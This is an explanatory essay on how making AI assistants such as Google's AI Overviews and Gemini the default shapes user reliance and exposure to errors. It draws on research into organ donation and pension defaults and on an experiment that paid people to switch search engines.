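# How default placement of AI assistants shapes user reliance and exposure to errors

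## What does it mean for an AI assistant to be the default?

A default is the option that takes effect if a person does nothing. AI assistants, programs that answer questions and carry out tasks requested in ordinary language, are increasingly defaults. In default placement, a company puts an assistant where users of a product will encounter it without having chosen it, such as at the top of a search page, behind a phone's power button or in a word processor's toolbar.

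A woman with high blood pressure and a headache types "can I take ibuprofen with blood pressure medicine" into Google, expecting a list of websites. Above the list she sees a few paragraphs of advice in an AI Overview, a summary written by a language model that Google shows for some queries. Her brother asks the ChatGPT app on his phone the same question. He may get much the same advice, but he installed the app, knows a machine is answering, and presumably has some opinion, from past use, of how far to trust it. His sister did not ask for an AI answer. She, or her phone's manufacturer, chose a search engine, and Google added the assistant later.

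Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, draw the same contrast between chatbots, which users choose, and overviews, which Google adds to ordinary search. They add that many readers may not realize a machine wrote the answer, but this is conjecture, since they used an automated crawler and had no human participants. The reach of overviews is better established, with Google reporting more than 2 billion users by mid-2025.

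AI Overviews began as an opt-in experiment in May 2023, according to PPC Land's trade-press history, *Explaining AI Overviews* (2026). A year later Google renamed the feature and launched it to users in the United States, and by May 2025 it covered 200 countries. AI Mode, Google's separate conversational search, also started as an opt-in. Google explained in *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) that AI Mode would not always get things right, so people should have to click to reach it. By August 2026 AI Mode had its own tab and more than a billion monthly users, and on phones a reader who expands an overview now finds a box for follow-up questions that leads into it. The product may well have improved enough to justify the change, but Google once treated opting in as a sensible precaution for an assistant that makes mistakes, and default placement removes it.

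### Degrees of placement

Default placement covers several arrangements, which differ in how much a user has to do before the assistant produces anything.

Users do nothing beyond searching to get an AI Overview, and Google alone decides when one appears. Google's help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* describes them as a core feature of Search that users cannot turn off. Users can select the "Web" filter after running a search to see only text links, but they have to select it again for each new search. In October 2026, Corbett's *You Can't Turn Off Google's AI Search, But You Can Avoid It* (2026) still offered only two workarounds. Website owners, by contrast, can opt out. Under pressure from the British competition regulator, Google gave them a setting in July 2026 that removes a whole site from its AI search features, although sites are still included by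 default.

Gemini, Google's assistant, is the system assistant on Android phones, the one that opens when the owner holds down the power button or says "Hey Google". Until recently, an owner could switch back to the older Google Assistant. Android Authority's *Google finally reveals exactly when your Android phone will lose Google Assistant* (2026) reported an email in which Google told users that it would remove this option over several weeks from September 4. In *Google has started killing Assistant on phones in favor of Gemini*, Simons (2026) reported being unable to find the option on three phones by the end of that month. Phones too old for Gemini, and phones in regions without it, keep the older assistant for now. An owner who wants neither can pick another company's assistant or "None" in the phone's settings. Google warns on a help page that deleting the Gemini app does not automatically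 remove Gemini as the default.

A phone's default assistant appears only after the owner presses or speaks, so that default mostly determines which assistant answers. Because an AI Overview determines whether an assistant answers at all, evidence about one kind of default may not apply to the other.

Companies also pay to be the default on phones. Peter Fitzgerald, a Google vice president, testified in an American antitrust case that Google pays Samsung a fixed monthly amount for every device that comes with Gemini, plus a share of revenue. According to Nylen, in *Google paid Samsung ‘enormous sums’ for Gemini AI app installs*, the payments began in January 2025, and Samsung had competing offers from Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI. The judge, Amit Mehta, has since limited such deals by requiring Google to renegotiate default contracts for its search engine or its AI app every year, according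 to Bloomberg Law's *Google Must Limit Default Contracts to One Year, Judge Rules* (2025). The opinion, reprinted by Picker (2025) in *Antitrust*, also bars Google from making payment for one of its apps depend on the placement of another, and from stopping a partner from distributing a rival's AI product. Google may still pay for default placement. The manufacturer and the AI company it has signed with therefore set a phone's default before its owner is involved.

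An assistant button inside a program people already use takes up some of their attention even if they never tap it. The BBC's *WhatsApp defends 'optional' AI tool that cannot be turned off* reported that when Meta's assistant appeared as a colored circle on the chat screen, WhatsApp called it "entirely optional", while users complained that they could not remove it. The two positions are compatible, because users could choose not to tap the circle but still had to see it.

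Microsoft has put buttons for its assistant, Copilot, into Word, Excel and PowerPoint. A user with a personal account can remove them by unticking a box, but Morgan notes in *How to remove AI from your life* that the setting covers one program on one device, so a person with all three programs on two computers has six boxes to untick. Technical advisers at Which?, the British consumer organization Morgan writes for, hear more requests to remove Copilot from Office than to remove any other AI feature. On a work or school account the box may be missing, because the organization's setup determines which controls its staff and students get. An office worker can therefore have an assistant that the worker did not choose and the employer did not choose very deliberately.

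In the brother's case, the assistant is an app that he has to find, install and open himself. The default is no assistant, so avoiding one takes no effort.

The same company's technology can be at several of these points at once. Gemini models write the overviews, the power button opens Gemini, and people can also seek out the Gemini app. A count of people who "use Gemini" could therefore mix those who chose to use it with those who opened it by pressing a button accidentally.

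### From seeing an answer to acting on it

The woman with the headache has had *exposure* as soon as the overview loads, because Google has shown her an assistant's output, whether or not she reads or believes it. If she scrolls past it to a health service's website that she knows, she has had only exposure.

*Uptake* is actual use, measured by the number of people or occasions. It is easy to identify with a chatbot, because someone has to type something, but harder when an answer appears automatically. Company figures can further obscure the difference between being shown an answer and using it. Google wrote in 2025 that more than a billion people "use" AI Overviews, but a count like that can include people who ran a search and never read the summary, so it is safest to read it as a measure of exposure. A monthly count for AI Mode, which people have to click into, comes closer to measuring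 uptake.

*Reliance* begins when she lets the answer determine what she believes or does. If she reads that an occasional dose is fine and takes a pill on that advice, she has relied on the overview. If she instead calls her pharmacist, and would have followed the pharmacist's advice regardless of what she had read, she has used the overview without relying on it. The call is *verification*, which means checking an answer against its cited source or another source.

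*Overreliance* is accepting an assistant's output when it is wrong. People often use the word more loosely. Webwise's *Explained*, an Irish guide to Meta's assistant for parents, describes over-reliance as depending on chatbots for important decisions without checking them. That definition includes people who trust a correct answer without checking it, as they do every day with bus timetables, usually with good reason. Whether unchecked reliance is a mistake depends on how often the answers are wrong and how much harm a wrong one would do. The narrower definition keeps those questions separate.

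Users can check an AI assistant's answer and still rely on it too much. Someone wrongly told that she can take ibuprofen might open the cited page, find the same bad advice there, and take the pill with more confidence. Overreliance also doesn't always cause harm. She probably won't notice any effect from one dose, but she might from a month of them.

Much of this looks the same to an outside observer. If she doesn't open a link, Google's logs record a results page and no click, whether she takes the pill or calls the pharmacist. Clicks are among the easiest things to count in search, but on their own they don't show whether anyone believed what they read.

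### How Google produces an AI Overview

Google's systems first determine whether to show an overview. The company's stated policy is to show one when it adds something to the ordinary results and confidence in its quality is high, and to hold back on highly sensitive or dangerous topics. Google does not publish the criteria, so Xu and colleagues measured how often overviews appeared. In March and April 2026, they ran 55,393 trending queries through Google from a single location in the United States, and 13.7% returned an overview.

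Phrasing strongly affected whether an overview appeared. Queries that opened with a question word such as "how" or "is" produced one 64.7% of the time, compared with 9.5% for other queries. Of the 35 queries that began with "can", as the woman's does, 34 produced one. The rate was 7.5% for politics and 26.6% for health, so any caution Google applies to sensitive subjects does not keep overviews out of medical searches. The health figure calls for some caution, though, because it rests on 278 queries in a sample that was more than half sports, and trending searches differ from everyday ones about headaches and pills. Xu and colleagues also suggest that inexperienced searchers may see more overviews because they are more likely to type whole questions, which seems plausible but cannot be tested with a crawler.

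To prepare an overview, the model generates a set of related queries, a step called query fan-out, and Google's ordinary ranking systems retrieve pages for them from the search index, according to Google's guide for website owners. In the guide's example, a search on fixing a weedy lawn leads to further searches on herbicides, removing weeds without chemicals and preventing weeds. Fan-out probably explains much of Xu and colleagues' finding that nearly 30% of the websites cited in overviews were absent from the first page of results for the same query, since the user's own query may never have retrieved those pages.

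A customized Gemini model then writes a summary from the retrieved pages, with links to them. The median overview in the sample had eight links, and the median health overview had eleven. An overview blends several pages into sentences that may appear on none of them. Google's older "featured snippets" copied a passage word for word from one page, so a reader at least saw text that a website had published.

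Working from retrieved pages is supposed to keep the model from making things up. Google says that overviews generally do not "hallucinate" as other language models might, but warns on its help page that they "can and will make mistakes". Both statements can be true, because an overview can be wrong without inventing anything, for example by relying on a bad page. Within days of the American launch in 2024, an overview suggested using glue to keep cheese on pizza, advice that came from an old forum post. Liz Reid, who ran Search at the time, blamed that period's errors on misinterpreted queries, missed nuance and "data voids", subjects on which the web has little good information.

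The summary can also depart from accurate pages. Xu and colleagues give the example of an overview that described Artemis II, NASA's crewed Moon mission, as orbiting the Moon, when the cited pages described a loop around the Moon without entering orbit. Another overview listed a vendor for Coachella festival tickets that none of its cited pages mentioned. That claim is unsupported, though it may still be true. About one in nine claims in their sample lacked support in the cited pages, conflicted with them, or concerned a point on which the pages disagreed. For the woman with the headache, the most likely problem is perhaps an omission. Every page the model draws on could be right about ibuprofen and blood pressure, and the summary could still leave out the one exception that covers her medicine.

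### Three claims about placement

The case for worrying about default placement rests on three claims, which need different evidence. The first is that placement widens use, because people tend to keep their defaults, and so many who would never install a chatbot end up with an assistant anyway. The second is that placement increases reliance. Someone given an assistant by default would be more likely to let its answer settle the matter, or less likely to check it, than someone who sought the assistant out, because the answer appeared in a place they already trusted. The third is that placement spreads errors, so that more people end up believing or doing something wrong than if each had gone looking for an answer.

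Any of these could be true while another is false. People who never wanted an assistant might distrust it more than people who sought one out, in which case default placement would increase the number of users but lower each person's reliance. Errors could still spread. If placement multiplied the audience for a wrong answer by ten and halved the share of readers who believed it, five times as many people would believe it. If Google had shown them all the same sentence, they would also all have the same false belief.

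## What do organ donation and pension defaults show?

The claim that default placement widens use draws on research on much older defaults set by governments and employers. Organ donation is the most famous case, and workplace pensions are probably the most carefully measured. In both, changing the default greatly increased enrollment but had much less effect on what enrollment was meant to increase, which was transplants and retirement savings.

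### Consent to organ donation

In 2003 Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein, then at Columbia University, published "Do Defaults Save Lives?" in *Science*. They asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. One group imagined moving to a state where people are donors only if they sign up (opt-in). Another imagined moving to a state where everyone is a donor unless they object (opt-out, or presumed consent). Both groups could keep or change that status. A third group had to choose with nothing preselected.

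Under opt-in, 42% agreed to be donors, compared with 82% under opt-out and 79% with no default. Switching took one mouse click, so effort can hardly explain the gap. The opt-out and no-default groups did not differ significantly, which suggests that most of these people were willing to donate and that the opt-in default kept many of them from agreeing. A default can therefore bring people closer to what they would choose if asked. If use of an AI assistant rises after a company makes it the default, some of the new users may already have wanted one.

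Johnson and Goldstein then compared European countries. In the four with opt-in laws, the share of people who counted as consenting ranged from 4% in Denmark to 28% in the Netherlands. In the seven with opt-out laws, it ranged from 86% in Sweden to 99.98% in Austria. When the Netherlands created its donor registry in 1998, it tried persuasion, mailing more than 12 million letters to a population of 15.8 million, but the consent rate did not change.

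These percentages measure different things, however. The Danish figure counts people who signed up, while the Austrian figure counts everyone who had not filed an objection, including people who had never thought about it. The Austrian figure therefore mostly shows how few Austrians objected strongly enough to do the paperwork.

The same paper also estimated actual donations, using data from 1991 to 2001 and adjusting for countries' transplant infrastructure, education and religion. Opt-out countries had 16.4 deceased donors per million people and opt-in countries had 14.1, a difference of 16%, whereas consent rates had differed roughly sixfold. The consent chart, rather than the donation estimate, became famous. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) note in *When and why defaults influence decisions* that the chart is often used in teaching about defaults and seems to have influenced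 several countries to change their laws.

### What happened when countries switched

Comparisons between countries are a weak test of donation defaults, because countries with different donation laws also differ in their hospitals, religion and road deaths. Following one country before and after its law changes removes many of those differences. Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues (2024), in *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates*, did this for Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales.

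The odds of donation in these countries were already rising by about 2.7% a year. After allowing for that trend and for the COVID-19 pandemic, Dallacker and colleagues found that the switch to opt-out was associated with a 1.7% fall in the odds, with a plausible range from a fall of about 7% to a rise of about 4%. They found no sign that donations grew faster in the years after a switch, as they might if the law needed time to work.

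A name on a register is only an early step toward a transplant. The person has to die in circumstances that leave the organs usable, a hospital has to recognize the potential donor, and a surgical team and a matching recipient have to be available. Spain, which has the world's highest donation rate, adopted opt-out in 1979, but donations did not start to rise until ten years later. Researchers attribute the rise to other changes, including a national network of transplant coordinators.

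In Chile, Sweden, Wales and some other places, doctors also need the family's consent. Under opt-out, the family may know only that the person did not object. Experiments that Dallacker and colleagues cite found that people see this as a weaker and more ambiguous sign of what someone wanted than signing up under opt-in. A family in doubt is more likely to refuse. By one earlier estimate, changing the default alone would increase organ recovery by 0% to 5% where doctors honor the family's wishes.

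*Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults* (Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues, 2025) looked at living donors, such as people who give a kidney to a relative or friend, as well as deceased donors. It compared six places that switched to opt-out between 2000 and 2023 (Slovakia, Argentina, Wales, England, the Netherlands and Scotland) with 18 countries that kept opt-in throughout. Deceased donors rose by an average of 1.21 per million people, or 7%, which was not statistically significant. Living donors fell by a statistically significant 4.59 per million, or 29%.

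Their explanation is that people under an opt-out law assume the organ shortage has been solved. In an experiment with 1,721 Austrians and Germans, those who read about an opt-out system were less willing to donate an organ to a friend or a stranger while alive, but no less willing to donate to close family. For friends, the drop appeared only when the description also gave a high registration rate, which suggests that participants took many registrations to mean there were enough organs.

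The drop in living donors is less certain than the headline figure suggests. All six places had an estimated fall, but it was statistically clear individually only in England, the Netherlands and Scotland. All three switched between May 2020 and March 2021, when hospitals were dealing with the pandemic. Comparing them with countries that also had the pandemic should remove some of the distortion, but only if the pandemic disrupted living donation about equally everywhere.

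Felder and Abbasi (2025), however, in *Does opt-out legislation crowd out living organ donations?*, compared 26 countries from 2002 to 2022 and estimated that opt-out laws were associated with more than nine extra transplants from deceased donors per million people, after adjusting for health spending and religion. Living donations were lower under opt-out, and the unadjusted average for all transplants was about 62 per million in both groups. Only the Netherlands changed its law within the sample, so this is again mostly a comparison between countries. Most of the opt-out countries are majority Catholic and most of the opt-in countries are not, which makes it hard to separate the law's effect from that of religion.

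Better evidence may be slow to arrive because so few countries can be studied. Dallacker and colleagues began with 39 opt-out countries and had to drop 34, mostly because they had switched before reliable records began. In some, doctors had presumed consent long before the law changed. The two studies that follow countries through a switch both include Argentina and Wales, and together they cover nine places, three of them in the United Kingdom. Results also vary widely between countries. Güntürkün and colleagues estimated that deceased donors rose by about five per million in Argentina and Wales and fell by about three per million in England. An average over so few cases rules out an effect anywhere near as large as the sixfold gap in consent, though opt-out may still help in some countries.

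### Automatic pension saving

Pensions allow a better test, because an employer can change the default for staff hired after a certain date and leave it unchanged for existing staff. Many employers in the United States offer a 401(k), a retirement account funded from employees' pay, often with matching contributions from the employer. Employees traditionally had to sign up, but under automatic enrollment the employer enrolls them at a preset contribution rate unless they decline.

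Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea published the classic study of automatic enrollment in pension plans in 2001, comparing employees hired before and after it was introduced. According to Jachimowicz and colleagues, the study found that employees were 50% more likely to take part when enrollment was the default. Later research repeatedly confirmed that automatic enrollment brings many more people into a plan but has a smaller effect on how much the average employee contributes.

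Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, asked how much of that extra saving lasts. They compared 62,430 people hired in the year after nine firms introduced automatic policies with 55,937 hired in the year before. Since some employees stayed for months and others for years, they converted each person's savings into a constant contribution rate, the steady share of pay that would have produced the same balance by the time the person left. Four of the firms introduced automatic enrollment by itself. The estimated effect at those firms shrank as the calculation took more of real life into account:

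| What the estimate includes | Extra saving, as a share of income |
|---|---|
| Contributions in the first year, projected forward | 2.20% |
| Contributions over five years | 1.84% |
| Employer contributions lost by leaving early | 1.48% |
| Money withdrawn after leaving | 0.62% |

The first drop occurs largely because many employees who were not enrolled automatically signed up later or raised their contributions, so part of the early gap closed without any default. The next drop comes from job changes, because some employers let staff keep the matching contributions only after several years, and many employees leave before then.

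Withdrawals matter most. On average, employees took 42% of their balance in cash when they left a job. For balances under $1,000, the employer could close the account and mail a check without asking the employee. Automatic enrollment creates many small balances, so a larger share of the money it brings in is cashed out.

At one of the four firms, which hired nearly 27,000 people over the two years, automatic enrollment raised the share of staff contributing by 72 percentage points in their fourth month. By then about a fifth of new hires had left, and those who stayed were contributing a default of only 2% of pay. After adjustment for differences between the two groups of employees, the lasting effect on saving was 0.17% of income, much smaller than the rise in sign-ups suggested.

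People also opt out more than early studies suggested. Some plans raise an employee's contribution by one percentage point each year unless the employee objects. An influential earlier study put acceptance of these increases at about 85%, but it mostly counted who had opted out before the first increase was due. Choi and colleagues checked whether contributions actually rose in 21 plans and found that 43% of employees accepted the first increase and 29% the third. Acceptance is higher, around 60%, in plans run by Vanguard, a large investment company. Many employees also kept paying attention to their pensions after enrollment. At the firms with automatic enrollment alone, about half of those still employed after five years had changed their contribution rate at least twice.

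An extra 0.62% of income is still worth having, since it is about a fifth of what employees at those firms saved without automatic enrollment. Nine firms is a small sample, and part of the erosion is specific to the United States, because many other countries do not let people withdraw their whole pension when they change jobs. The tendency of employees to catch up on their own is probably more general, and it is relevant to AI assistants because some people who do not get one by default will install one later. A comparison made in the first month would miss those later installations and overstate the default's lasting effect on who uses an assistant.

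### Why people keep a default

Psychologists usually offer three explanations: endorsement, ease and endowment. Endorsement means that people take the default as a recommendation from whoever set it. A new employee might assume the company chose a 4% contribution because 4% is sensible. Ease is the effort saved by leaving things alone. Endowment is the tendency to treat the default as something one already has, so giving it up feels like a loss. Johnson and Goldstein suggested much the same three causes in 2003.

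Ease is the simplest explanation to express mathematically. Felder and Abbasi use a model by the economists Alberto Abadie and Sebastien Gay, in which *v* is how strongly a person prefers being a donor to not being one, and *c* is the trouble of registering a choice. Under opt-in, only people with *v* greater than *c* sign up. Under opt-out, only people with *v* below −*c* object. The default determines the outcome for everyone in between, whose preference in either direction is too weak to justify the paperwork. If *F*(*x*) is the share of people whose *v* is below *x*, this group's share is *F*(*c*) − *F*(−*c*). It grows when switching gets harder and when more people are close to indifferent. Ease cannot fully explain the effect of defaults, though, because Johnson and Goldstein found a gap of 40 percentage points when switching took one click.

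Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 results from experiments and field studies, with 73,675 participants, to see how large default effects are and what makes them larger. The average effect was *d* = 0.68, meaning that the opt-out and opt-in groups' averages differed by 0.68 standard deviations, a measure of how much individuals vary. If outcomes follow a bell curve, the average person in the opt-out group is ahead of about 75% of the opt-in group. In studies with a yes-or-no choice, the default raised the share of people picking an option by about 27 percentage points, which would take an option chosen by 40% of people to 67%.

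Few real defaults will have exactly that effect. Of the 58 results, 46 were clearly positive, ten were indistinguishable from zero and two were negative, meaning that preselecting an option made people less likely to end up with it. Sampling error accounted for only about 2% of the variation among results, and real differences between studies accounted for the rest.

To explain those differences, Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained coders rate how strongly each study's design was likely to trigger each of the three channels. Studies that scored higher on endorsement or endowment had larger effects. Ease made no measurable difference, perhaps because the experimenters rarely varied it. Real institutions do vary it. Chile, for example, at one point replaced a checkbox for refusing organ donation with a notarized statement. Defaults also had larger effects on consumer choices and smaller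 effects on environmental choices. Together, these factors left most of the variation unexplained, and the ratings are guesses about what participants were thinking, so the ranking of the channels is tentative.

### The dispute over publication bias

Defaults are a type of nudge, an intervention that changes how a choice is presented without removing any options. In 2022, researchers began to openly dispute whether nudges work at all. Stephanie Mertens and colleagues had pooled several hundred results and reported an average effect of *d* = 0.43. Critics replied that journals are more likely to publish positive findings, so an average of published studies will be too high.

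Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalyzed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, using a method that estimates how many unfavorable results are missing. The average effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04. For nudges that change the structure of a choice, which include defaults, it fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a range from zero to 0.43. The data for this group fitted an effect and no effect about equally well, so they called the question undecided. They found stronger evidence against an effect for nudges that only provide information or reminders.

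Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, tried three other corrections and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08. They nevertheless made an exception for defaults, which they said could still have large and consistent effects. The team included Goldstein, who co-wrote the original organ donation paper. They based this exception on the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues, so it depends on that analysis being sound.

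Jachimowicz and colleagues ran their own checks for missing studies, one of which suggested that eight were missing and that adding them would raise the average to 0.80. Researchers may not have bothered to publish more evidence for an effect that was already widely accepted. The team advised caution because such checks can mislead when results vary this much. In a separate, smaller analysis, *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* pooled 14 default effects and found an average of 0.58, with a range from 0.17 to 1.00.

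The argument has continued. Stehlík (2025), in *Signal vs. Noise*, describes a synthesis of 14 meta-analyses, covering more than 1,600 studies, in which the average effect of nudges was small and became indistinguishable from zero after correction. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, objects to both sides' numbers because, in its view, an average of such different interventions is meaningless, with or without correction. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) similarly argues that a single average cannot give the effect of any particular nudge.

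That objection seems right, and it matters more for defaults than the exact correction. Publication bias could well have inflated the average effect of 0.68, but it could not have produced a 72-point jump in pension participation, measured from payroll records at a firm with tens of thousands of new employees. Some defaults plainly have very large effects on sign-ups, but the average is a poor forecast for a new default in a setting nobody has tested, as is the case for most AI assistants.

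### From a setting to an answer

The evidence from organ donation and pensions applies best to the choice of which assistant a device opens. A phone's owner sets this once or never, and has to find a menu to change it. Many owners probably have only a weak preference, so by Felder and Abbasi's reasoning the manufacturer's choice will usually stand. In Behavioral Scientist's *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default*, Jachimowicz and co-authors suggest that defaults are more persuasive when people care less about the choice, giving search engines as an example.

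Inertia explains why an AI Overview is on a reader's screen, but not why she would believe it. An organ donor's status holds for decades without further thought, and a pension contribution leaves each paycheck whether or not the employee looks. But Google's default can affect the health of the woman who searched for ibuprofen only if she relies on the summary, and next week she will see a different answer to a different question, which she may or may not rely on.

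Opting out also takes more repetition with AI overviews than with organ donation. An Austrian who doesn't want to donate files one objection, but a searcher who dislikes overviews has to filter them out at every search, though she can scroll past any one of them in a moment.

The three channels may still apply to each answer, but differently. Reading a paragraph takes less effort than opening several websites, so ease favors the overview on every search. The overview's position at the top of the page could look like Google's endorsement, at least to people who trust Google. Endowment seems less likely to matter, because users have had no time to grow attached to an answer that has just appeared.

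Haste could make the default stronger, and people often search in a hurry. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, Jiang and Albarracín, 2021) reports four experiments in which people with less time to decide were more influenced by defaults that committed them to an action. But the participants were deciding whether to keep a preselected option, not whether a statement was true.

People who encounter an assistant repeatedly can also learn from the experience, as employees did when they adjusted their pension contributions. They may start skipping overviews after catching an obvious mistake, or stop checking them after getting a hundred useful answers. How well they learn depends on whether they notice the mistakes. An employee can check her next payslip to see whether her pension contribution is too high, but a searcher may never find out that an overview left out the exception for her medicine.

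## What do search-engine defaults show?

Search engines are a closer precedent for AI assistants than pensions or organ donation, because people use them many times a day and can replace them in under a minute. The default search engine is the one a browser uses when someone types a question into the address bar. Google spends about $26 billion a year to be that default in browsers and on Android phones, but says people use Google because it is better and could easily switch. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) paid people to change search engines and tracked what they did afterward, to find out how much of Google's market share comes from preference and how much from the default.

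### Paying people to use Bing

In March and April 2024, Allcott and colleagues recruited American adults through Prolific, a company that supplies paid survey participants. All of them used a desktop or laptop with either Chrome, which defaults to Google, or Microsoft Edge, which defaults to Microsoft's search engine, Bing. 2,354 people installed a browser extension that recorded which search engine they used, and 1,461 of them met the study's conditions and kept the extension for the full two months. Before the experiment, 96% of participants did most of their searching on Google.

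Chance decided which of four groups each Google user joined:

- The control group got instructions for changing their browser bookmarks, which had nothing to do with search.
- The active-choice group had to say which search engine they wanted as their default, and then got help setting it.
- The two-day group got an offer of $10 to make Bing their default for two days. Nobody told them to switch back afterward.
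- The two-week group got an offer of $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, and then had to choose a default again without payment.

Only 1.2% of Google users in the active-choice group switched to Bing. That is about two of the group's 149 people, so the true rate could be somewhat higher. Still, the result is very different from that of Johnson and Goldstein's organ donation experiment, where removing the opt-in default nearly doubled consent. Most Google users apparently already have the search engine they would choose if asked.

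Google users' preference was often weak, though. Bing's share of searches during the two weeks was 31% with an offer of $1, 64% with $10, and 74% with $25.

Of the people who accepted an offer to switch to Bing for two weeks, 33% stayed with it when they had to choose again. People who accept such an offer may already like Bing more, so it is safer to compare everyone who got an offer, including those who refused, with the active-choice group. Bing had 22% of searches in the offer group at the end of the experiment and 2.5% in the active-choice group. Both groups had chosen freely, but only the offer group had spent time with Bing. When Allcott and colleagues asked people why they had stayed, 66% said that Bing was better than they had expected and 57% said that they had got used to it.

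People who accepted the two-day offer to switch to Bing were much like phone customers whose provider changes a default and never mentions it again. They still did 66% of their searches on Bing after a week, 60% after two weeks and 46% after two months. Of those who stayed with Bing, 38% said they preferred it, while 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort.

By the end, Bing had 35% of searches among people who had completed two weeks of using it and 46% among people who had accepted the two-day offer, although one would expect the longer trial to persuade more people to stay. This is probably because the two-week group had to choose a search engine again and the two-day group did not. People in the two-day group who preferred Google could therefore stay on Bing just because they didn't think about switching.

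Allcott and colleagues also tested what happens when the default gets worse. For half of the people with the $10 two-week offer, the extension reversed the order of Bing's results without their knowledge, putting the best link on each page last. They clicked the top link on about 8% of searches instead of 24%, and they rated Bing lower than other participants did. Yet when they chose again, Bing's share was only 3.4 percentage points lower. That difference could be due to chance, but the data are also compatible with a drop of up to nine points.

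### A model of leaving the default

To separate the reasons for staying, Allcott and colleagues fitted the results to a model in which a user leaves a default only under two conditions. She has to be paying attention to the choice, and the gain she expects from the alternative has to exceed the cost of switching. If *φ* is the share of users who never pay attention, *g* is the gain a user expects and *c* is the cost of switching, then the share who leave is

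(1 − *φ*) × P(*g* > *c*)

where P(*g* > *c*) is the proportion of users for whom the expected gain exceeds the cost.

The estimated switching cost was negligible, equivalent to less than half a cent per two weeks of use. Inattention mattered much more. An estimated 34% of users never consider which search engine to use, with a plausible range of 20% to 41%. The rest have an estimated 82% chance of considering it in any two-week period.

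Many people in the two-day group who strongly preferred Google did not make the effort to return to it. Allcott and colleagues therefore reject the explanation that people were sensibly ignoring a setting that mattered little to them. If that were the reason, those with a strong preference would have switched back.

Suppose 100 people use Chrome, with Google as the default. According to the model, 34 of them never think about their search engine. Of the other 66, about two (2.7%) believe Bing would suit them better. The effort of switching is tiny, but it still deters some of them because so many users are close to indifferent, and the model estimates that just over one person ends up using Bing. If Chrome instead made all 100 choose, about three would pick Bing.

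Now suppose Chrome makes Bing the default. The 34 inattentive people stay on Bing. The other 66 try it, and the share of them who prefer it rises from 2.7% to about 18%, so 12 stay and 54 go back to Google. Bing ends up with 46 users. If the inattentive people have the same tastes as everyone else, as the model assumes, about 28 of the 34 would be happier with Google.

| Arrangement on Chrome | On Google | On Bing |
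|---|---|---|
| Google is the default | 99 | 1 |
| Everyone must choose at the start | 97 | 3 |
| Bing is the default | 54 | 46 |
| Bing is the default for two weeks, then everyone must choose | 82 | 18 |

The jump from 2.7% to 18% comes entirely from experience with Bing, which is what economists call an *experience good*, a product whose quality people can judge only by using it. Google users expected Bing to be almost as bad as the version with the reversed results. Those who tried the normal version raised their rating by about a third of the original gap between the two search engines. That change was worth only 21 cents per two weeks, but it changed many people's choice of search engine because so many were nearly indifferent.

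Google's default can therefore protect its market share even though almost nobody is eager to switch, because Chrome users who never try Bing don't find out that they might like it. The small group of Bing users in the experiment did not learn anything comparable from trying Google, presumably because they already knew what it was like.

### Simulated policies

Allcott and colleagues used the model to predict how different rules would change the American desktop market, where Bing starts with an 11% share. The first rule was a choice screen, which asks users to pick a provider, usually when they set up a device or browser. Adding one to Chrome would raise Bing's share by 1.3 percentage points. Adding one to Edge as well would slightly increase Google's share, because more Edge users would leave Bing than Chrome users would adopt it.

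Making Bing the default in every browser would raise its share by 39 percentage points but leave users worse off by the equivalent of $73 per person per year. Most of that loss falls on people who strongly prefer Google and never switch back. The estimate depends on how strong the strongest preferences are assumed to be. Allcott and colleagues capped them at $25 per two weeks, the largest payment they had offered. With a cap of $50, the loss rises to about $110 a year.

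A delayed choice screen would combine the two policies by making Bing the default for two weeks and then requiring users to choose. Google's share would fall by 15 points, and users would be no worse off on average. Even if every user were attentive and knew both products well, Google would keep about three-quarters of the market, so most of its lead seems to reflect what people want.

The 39-point estimate is probably too high as a long-run forecast. It assumes, from two months of data, that a third of users will stay inattentive forever. Omar Vasquez Duque writes in ProMarket, an antitrust publication at the University of Chicago, that after Yahoo became Firefox's default search engine in the United States in 2014, its share of desktop searches rose by about two percentage points relative to an estimate built from other countries. Within a year, the effect was no longer distinguishable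 from zero. Firefox users may pay more attention to their software than most people, but some apparently inattentive users do seem to switch back eventually.

The effects of a default could also build up over time. Search engines use people's clicks to improve their results, so a default that brings in more users could make the product better. *The Competitive Effects of Search Engine Defaults* (Hovenkamp, 2024) presents a theoretical model in which default status shifts a search engine's share by *σ* / 2(*t* − *η*), where *σ* is the switching cost, *t* measures how much users' tastes differ, and *η* is how much quality improves as more people use the product. When *η* is close to *t*, even a small switching cost produces a large shift.

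Allcott and colleagues found little sign of such a large *η* in Bing's records. They estimated that if Bing had access to all of Google's data, clicks on its top result would rise from 23.5% to 24.8% of searches. They consider this analysis more speculative than their experiment because it relies on searches that were new to Bing and on strong assumptions about why clicks changed.

### Limits of the experiment

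The participants were younger and better educated than American adults overall, and people who fill in surveys for money may respond more readily to a $10 offer than other people. Few of them are likely to have taken part on a computer managed by an employer, so the experiment is probably weak evidence about office workers whose employers choose which assistant appears in Word.

Several of the researchers have ties to Google or Microsoft. Allcott, Castillo and Musolff previously worked at Microsoft Research. Gentzkow has consulted for Google in litigation and belonged to a research network that Microsoft funded. Microsoft also supplied the Bing records, although the team wrote in ProMarket that the company had no right to review the paper. Google can point to the 1.2% who switched when asked, and Microsoft can point to the third who stayed after trying Bing. The researchers registered their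 planned analysis before collecting data, which limited their freedom to pick convenient results.

The experiment did not cover phones, where changing a default may be harder. *Competition by Design* (Kandula, Cohney and Mayer) describes a study by researchers at Princeton and Melbourne meant to fill this gap. It has 15 conditions, six on computers and nine on iPhones. In one, a small program on the phone automatically makes DuckDuckGo, a search engine that emphasizes privacy, the default. In others, the owner has to choose from a list that puts Google last or leaves it out. The researchers planned to check later whether any changes had lasted. In September 2025 they were still collecting data and had no results to report.

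### Choice screens in practice

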